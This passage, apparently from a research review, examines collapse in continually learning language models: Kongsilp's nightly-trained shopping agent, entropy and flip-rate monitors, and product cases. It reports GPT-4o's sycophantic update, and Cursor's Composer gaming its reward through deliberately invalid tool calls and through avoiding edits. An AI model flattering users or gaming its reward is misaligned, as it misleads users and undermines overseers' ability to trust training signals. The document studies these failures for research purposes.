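Wu et al. report the erratic rise in entropy on GPQA. This rise would stop a low-entropy alarm from going off just when the votes had become unanimous. In contrast, He et al. found that majority voting on open maths problems lowered entropy faster than training on true answers did. Entropy can therefore move in either direction even for the same kind of reward.

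The alarm also averages entropy over all the tokens, so it can miss a failure in the final answer. Shafayat and colleagues' model wrote incoherent text and then ended every answer with 1. If such a rollout has 299 tokens with an entropy of 1 and a final token with an entropy of 0, the average is 0.997, so the constant answer barely changes it. Pooling the final answers to different questions, as Lim and colleagues pool a classifier's predictions over a batch, would reveal the failure.

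An entropy threshold could also raise false alarms. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so a healthy language model already has low average entropy, and useful training can lower it further. The threshold would have to be set for each model and task. SAR finished below the un-adapted model in Liu and colleagues' streams. With the robust model, it scored 50.0% in one order, compared with 59.9% without adaptation.

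The extinction study proposes tracking the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, which can be computed without knowing the correct answers. In the study's runs, the flip rate rose early, while correct and wrong answers competed, then fell before accuracy visibly declined. But it also falls when a model settles on correct answers, so a trainer can use it to tell that the votes are about to become fixed, but not whether they will be right.

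No statistic based only on the outputs can reliably detect a fluent model that gives a different wrong answer to each question. Its answers have normal lengths, vary from question to question and agree across rollouts, just as a good model's answers do.

### Losing variety and skills

A classifier has to give only one answer per picture, so losing the alternatives does no harm once that answer is correct. A language model often has to give several different answers to the same prompt. If someone asks for ten story ideas, ten versions of the best one are a poor result, even if each is well written.

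Variety also matters when a hard problem has only one correct answer, because a model can try it repeatedly. Suppose training raises the chance of solving one problem from 60% to 100% but lowers the chance of solving another from 5% to 0.5%. Average accuracy on single attempts, the usual measure, rises from about 33% to 50%, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 64 attempts falls from 96% to 27%. Song and colleagues observed this kind of loss when they trained models on answers the models had approved themselves.

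Skills that the current tasks do not use can also decline. To check for this, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with their method on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others. After training on GPQA, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 70.0% on MATH-500, stayed at 10.0% on AIME 2025 and rose by 2.4 points on AMC. Training on any of the three maths sets raised accuracy on GPQA, but only to between 18.8% and 24.4%, which is no better than guessing.

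These results show little narrowing, but they come from a method designed to limit damage, and all four tests are exams. The tests could not detect a loss of skill at translation or conversation, or an agent that stops taking a necessary action, as Kongsilp's shopping agent did when it stopped buying.

### Telling constant output from scattered errors

If collapse in continually learning language models has the same mechanism as collapse in test-time adaptation, answers should depend less and less on the question as training continues. The reward would determine whether the first sign is short answers, repetition or agreement on one number.

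If the errors-that-cancel view is right, side effects should add up under confidence rewards, while majority votes on varied problems should produce scattered mistakes and leave the model fluent. If the source-of-signal view is right, the model should fail in ways the grader doesn't detect, so constant output should appear under an outside check only if it passes that check.

To distinguish these outcomes, researchers could measure how much the final answers depend on the questions:

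I = H(all answers pooled) − average H(answers to one question)

I is log 100, or 4.61, for a model that gives 100 questions 100 different answers, each with full certainty, and 0 for a model that gives them all the same answer. Because I doesn't measure correctness, researchers would compare it with accuracy on questions whose answers they know. If both fall, the output is becoming degenerate, but if accuracy falls while I stays high, the model is settling on different wrong answers to different questions.

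The most informative experiment would train two copies of one model on the same problems by majority vote, one with open answers and the other with four options. It would need many varied problems, equal numbers of updates and a run well beyond the point where accuracy usually peaks. If the errors-that-cancel view is right, *I* should fall towards zero on the multiple-choice version but stay high on the open one. If the same-mechanism view is right, *I* should eventually fall towards zero on both.

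## Learning from users and daily work over weeks and months

The language models described so far mostly trained on exam-style questions. A model that learns on the job would get new work every day, and people would react to what it did. Kongsilp's study of the nightly learner comes closest to testing this, with 127 simulated runs. Most runs lasted two weeks to two months, and six lasted a year.

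### A shopping agent that trains every night

In the main experiments, the agent, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, shops in WebShop, a simulated online store with 1,000 products. Each day it gets 30 requests, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. For each one, it searches and browses until it buys something or reaches a limit of 15 steps. A simulated user reacts, and a judge picks the day's lessons. Overnight, the adapter trains for at most 40 updates to imitate those lessons and the most recent earlier ones. Each morning the agent is tested on 50 requests it never trains on and scored from 0 to 100 by how well its purchases match the requests.

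Kongsilp first compared several judges over 14 days, with five runs each (one self-judging run crashed):

| Who picks the lessons | What the judge sees | Exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own score | the true outcome | 63.2 |
| A fixed rule | the kind of reaction the simulated user chose | 41.6 |
| The agent itself | its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The agent, also hearing the user | the same, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
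| Nobody (no training) | – | 14.2 |

Self-judging worked well at first. After a week, agents that judged their own work averaged 55, agents that also got feedback from the user averaged 45, and agents trained on true outcomes averaged 62. By day 14, all nine self-judging runs scored lower than they had on day 7.

Kongsilp then did five year-long runs of the agent that judges itself and hears the user. The average score peaked at 52 around day 6, after at most 240 updates. It fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. Three of the five runs finished at 0 and the best at 19, so most collapsed, but perhaps not all. The only year-long run with true outcomes climbed to 64 in its first two weeks, never fell below 55 after that and finished at 61.

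The adapter's design made little difference. Kongsilp tried halving the learning rate every four days, and also adding a new adapter every two days while freezing the older ones. All four designs scored between 46 and 53 on day 7 and between 26 and 38 on day 14.

Nearly everything the agent learned, and later lost, was the habit of completing a purchase. Before training, it bought something on 19% of exam requests, and those purchases scored 67 on average, for an overall score of about 13. After two weeks of lessons chosen by true outcomes, it bought on 99% of requests and its purchases scored 63 on average, for an overall score of about 62. Its choice of products had not improved. In the 12 runs that had collapsed by day 14, the agent bought on 4% of requests, and almost never buying, whatever the request, is close to degenerate output.

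### When users are polite or cannot see the result

A user's reaction could replace the agent's own judgement if the reaction is interpreted correctly. Kongsilp trained a second small model to interpret reactions and kept it frozen so that the agent's updates could not affect it. The second model is given the request and the user's reaction, but not what the agent did.

An early version did fairly well when the user said plainly whether the purchase was right. The agent got at most seven lessons in 14 days, yet four of the five runs ended between 34 and 59.

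Kongsilp then made the simulated users more lifelike. Some thanked the agent for trying and left, while others gave vague answers or moved on without a word. In three of five runs, an improved reader misclassified one to three polite give-ups as successes on the first night. In one case, it gave the user's warm thanks its top score even though the agent had bought nothing. After that single night of training, the three runs scored between 0 and 3 and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57.

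A rough calculation shows that this can easily happen. An untrained agent buys nothing on about 24 of its 30 daily requests, and the simulated user gives up on about half of those. On recorded reactions, the reader classified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as success. At that rate, the first day would produce about two false lessons on average, with an 87% chance of at least one.

The next reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good. It misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints. At that rate, the chance of a false lesson from a dozen give-ups on the first day would be about 11%. One of five runs learned from a give-up on the first night, and that run stayed at 0 for all 60 days.

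The other four runs' scores fell from 53 to 60 on day 14 to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, although failed attempts made up only 2% to 10% of their lessons. Their average on day 60 was about 18, slightly above the untrained level, so they lost most of what they had learned but did not collapse.

Kongsilp leaves the cause of the fading open, but repetition is one possibility. Clear approval was rare, so these agents got about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for agents trained on true outcomes. Each night's training replays the latest 40 to 50 lessons, which cover about three weeks at two lessons a day but only about two days at 20. The agents with fewer lessons therefore trained on each one many more times.

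In the shop, users always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also tested the agent on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark where the customer can't see the database that the agent is supposed to change. Over 30 days, 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted as lessons were failures. The reader interpreted the customers' messages correctly, but the customers were sincerely thanking the agent for work it had not done. The larger agent, with 1.7 billion parameters, went from completing 23% of exam tasks to completing 4%.

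In conversations recorded before any training, the reader found approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, so approval raised the odds of success about eightfold. But the larger agent solved only 11% of retail tasks at the start, so only about half of the accepted lessons would come from successes. On airline tasks, the reader found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures. If a quarter of attempts succeed, only about 6% of the accepted lessons would come from successes. One likely reason is that some airline tasks require the agent to refuse what the customer wants, so approval in those cases is a sign of failure.

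Choosing lessons by true outcomes didn't prevent a decline here either. The larger agent's overall score fell from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while retail fell from 11% to 6% and telecom, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The lessons were all correct, so wrong labels can't explain the declines. They look more like forgetting, which is compatible with the source-of-signal view.

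### How far to trust these results

Both models are tiny by current standards, and a larger one might judge its own work much better. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the one in the shop. The labelling guide for the final reader includes an example almost identical to a give-up that had ruined an earlier run, so the reader's success with that user is not an independent test. Most conditions had only three to five runs. The τ²-bench experiments had no untrained runs for comparison, and changes of less than about 10 points are within the noise. The study is a single-author preprint funded by the author's company, though the data and code are public.

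The comparison with true outcomes also has a flaw, because only agents trained with the other judges got retries. When one of those judges rejected an attempt in the shop, the agent got one retry with a hint. A successful retry became a lesson, and the agent also trained to prefer it to the failed attempt. This extra training could explain part of the gap. Retries alone don't always cause a decline, since most runs with the fixed rule or the early reader kept their gains for two weeks. But those runs had at most seven lessons each, so they had very few successful retries to learn from.

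Kongsilp's main statistical result is that agents with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14, with a correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs. This correlation is partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. It weakens to −0.61 when the runs with true outcomes are left out, and is weak among self-judging runs alone.

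The first night gives cleaner evidence, because every agent started at about the same level. Of the 20 shop runs that used a reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 collapsed. The runs used different readers and users, so this is still not a controlled experiment.

One bad lesson can do a lot of damage here, yet He and colleagues' model got better at other problems after training on 32 problems with wrong majority answers. The view that errors cancel may explain the difference. Wrong answers to unrelated maths problems have little in common, but failed shopping attempts usually share the flaw that the agent never buys anything. There are also at most six lessons on the first night, so there are few others to outweigh a bad one.

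The training methods also differ. Majority voting stops changing the model once all rollouts agree, whereas the shopping agent keeps imitating a failed attempt every night the replay includes it. In the first runs that collapsed, every step of an attempt also counted as a separate example, so a failed 15-step attempt weighed as much as five three-step purchases. Kongsilp later gave each attempt equal weight and waited for five new lessons before training, but two of five runs still collapsed.

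### Products that learn from live use

Companies have already released models trained on users' reactions, and the best-known failure came from a single update. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

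According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

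The trial with users measured their approval, which was also part of the training reward, so it was likely to miss a model that had become too eager to please. This case resembles the failures that received thanks in Kongsilp's work more than a classifier's collapse. It is weak evidence about damage that builds up over many updates, because it followed a single release and the previous version was still intact.

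Other products update far more often. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how it learns from the suggestions that people accept or reject. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

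0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Always making the same suggestion would fail here, because programmers would reject it nearly every time.

Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, people accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before, and the acceptance rate rose because the model showed fewer unwanted ones.

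Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor released a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the weights and tests for significant regressions. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

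Composer also found loopholes in its reward. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it avoided the negative reward. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. They say the editing rate would otherwise have dropped steeply. Kongsilp's shopping agent also ended up avoiding the action it was meant to take, but in its case because it had learned to imitate failures.

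*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the longest record of this kind, describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them to the public between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month, and tested each for seven days against its predecessor. Seven of the eight increased user engagement. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth.

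Version 12 was the exception, as it hardly changed how many people used the characters, and use per person fell by 2.9%. Yet a reward model trained on user conversations scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the first reward model. They now treat a large disagreement between the two models as a warning and aim to keep the rate from the first below 65%. As with majority voting, the reward kept improving while the result people cared about got worse.

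Their data also shows that a learned judge can go out of date. A reward model trained on preferences collected up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 61% of comparisons in live chats from its latest batch, but on only 50% to 51% in later batches, no better than chance. Adding new preferences restored its accuracy. Kongsilp froze the reader so the agent could not corrupt it, but a frozen reader might not stay accurate with real users for a year.

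Nie and colleagues at Meta found users' behaviour too noisy to serve as the main reward and relied mostly on trained annotators. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes updating models from their experience in use, with no human annotation, and calls this a virtuous cycle. But Meta's experience suggests that much of the improvement depended on the annotators.

### What a staged release changes

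These products differ from an adapting classifier in how often they update and in what happens before an update reaches everyone:

| System | Learning signal | Time between updates | Check before full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with Tent | its own confidence | one batch of images | none |
| Kongsilp's agent | attempts accepted by a judge | one night | none |
| Cursor Tab | accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5–2 hours | none described |
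| Composer | users' responses | as little as five hours | test suites |
| CharacterFlywheel | annotators' preferences and user behaviour | about a month | offline tests, safety review, A/B test |
| GPT-4o | several rewards, including user ratings | about two months | offline tests, expert trials, A/B test |

When a classifier updates after every batch, it processes the next batch with the changed weights, whether or not the change was an improvement. A staged release keeps each version fixed long enough for people to test it and, if necessary, return to an earlier one. The tests also add outside information, such as correct answers to a set of programming tasks. A model could then train on its own confidence while external tests help determine which versions are kept.

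Large batches also help, but only against scattered mistakes. One conversation in which a shopping agent politely gives up can make up most of its first night of training data, but it hardly matters among billions of tokens from many users. If most users prefer flattery, collecting more of their ratings makes that preference clearer in the data.

Meta's process also differs in that each version starts again from Llama 3.1 rather than from the previous version's weights. Learning carries over through the growing dataset. Some errors can still pass between versions, because that dataset includes responses written by models. Restarting also doesn't prevent the loss of skills that the new objective doesn't cover. The last version before the public launch scored 50.5% on a maths benchmark and 66.6% on a programming benchmark, compared with 68.0% and 86.0% for the ordinary Llama model.

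A series of small declines could still get through a staged release. Suppose a company tests each new version on 1,000 questions and accuracy is around 70%. If the results for two versions are independent, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, so the test would usually miss a drop of half a point. After 20 releases with a drop of that size, accuracy would be 10 points lower, even though each version had seemed about as good as the last. At one release every five hours, that would take just over four days. Comparing each version with a fixed early version, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

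The published product results mostly lack that comparison, but *AIGQ* (2026) does isolate the effect of updating. It describes a model that suggests search queries on the homepage of the shopping site Taobao. Daily reinforcement learning from clicks raised the click rate in an A/B test, but the test lasted only ten days. Kongsilp's self-judging agents were still well above their starting level after a week. Even at its fastest pace, Composer would get only about 1,750 new versions in a year, compared with 117,000 updates in a long classifier run, though each of Composer's updates uses far more data.

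### Learning without changing the weights

An agent can also store what it learns in a written memory instead of changing its weights. In July 2026, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested this in *Learning on the Job* (not the 2025 coding study of the same name). Their agents handled 97 banking tasks for a simulated customer and could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent wrote a short rule for handling that situation, which it could look up later. Each task came up four times, each time in a new conversation.

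Some agents learned only whether they had succeeded, while others also got the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Mistral Large completed 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% when it learned only from success or failure, and 17.0% when it also got corrections. With corrections, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7%. The rules one model wrote also helped other models. Mistral Large reached 28.9% when it read Claude Sonnet 5's rules.

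Updating a model's weights on some inputs can damage its answers to others. Here the weights never change, so a lesson about one task can alter the model's answers to unrelated tasks only if the agent looks it up. People can also read a bad rule and delete it, and deleting the whole memory restores the original agent.

It may also limit the benefits. When an agent first tried the later tasks, its memory already held rules from many others, but it succeeded about as often as it did without memory. The rules helped mainly when a task was repeated, whereas changes to shared weights can improve answers to problems the model has never seen. Tablan and colleagues did not test new types of task.

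The agent still has to know which feedback to trust. In this study the feedback was always correct. If the agent had relied on customers' thanks instead, it could have written rules based on failed work, much as Kongsilp's agent trained on failed work. Rules can also mislead an agent on tasks it already handles. Of the 13 tasks Mistral Large solved at least once without memory, it still solved 10 with corrections, though chance could explain a loss that small. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once.

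### What would settle the matter

Modest experiments could resolve Kongsilp's main uncertainties. Researchers could add one failed attempt to the first night's lessons in a randomly chosen half of the runs to test whether a single bad lesson causes the collapse. They could limit an agent trained on true outcomes to two lessons a day, as Kongsilp suggests, to test whether having too few lessons causes the fading. They could also give retries to every judge or to none, and repeat the self-judging runs with much larger models.

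A test in a product would need to run longer, for at least a year, and compare three copies of the same model. One copy would keep updating from its latest weights, another would never change, and a third would regularly restart from the original weights and train on the full record of past use. The company would randomly assign a small share of users to each copy. It would measure results that don't depend on immediate approval, such as whether code still works a month later, and test skills that users rarely need.

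If the continually updated copy fell below the unchanged one and stayed there, it would have collapsed. If it stayed above the unchanged copy but fell below the copy that restarts, its accumulated updates would be doing harm, masked by the gains from new learning. Regularly checking the training signal against true outcomes would help explain a decline. If the signal became less accurate before performance fell, the model was probably learning from its own mistakes or its users' mistakes. If the signal stayed accurate, forgetting would be the more likely cause.
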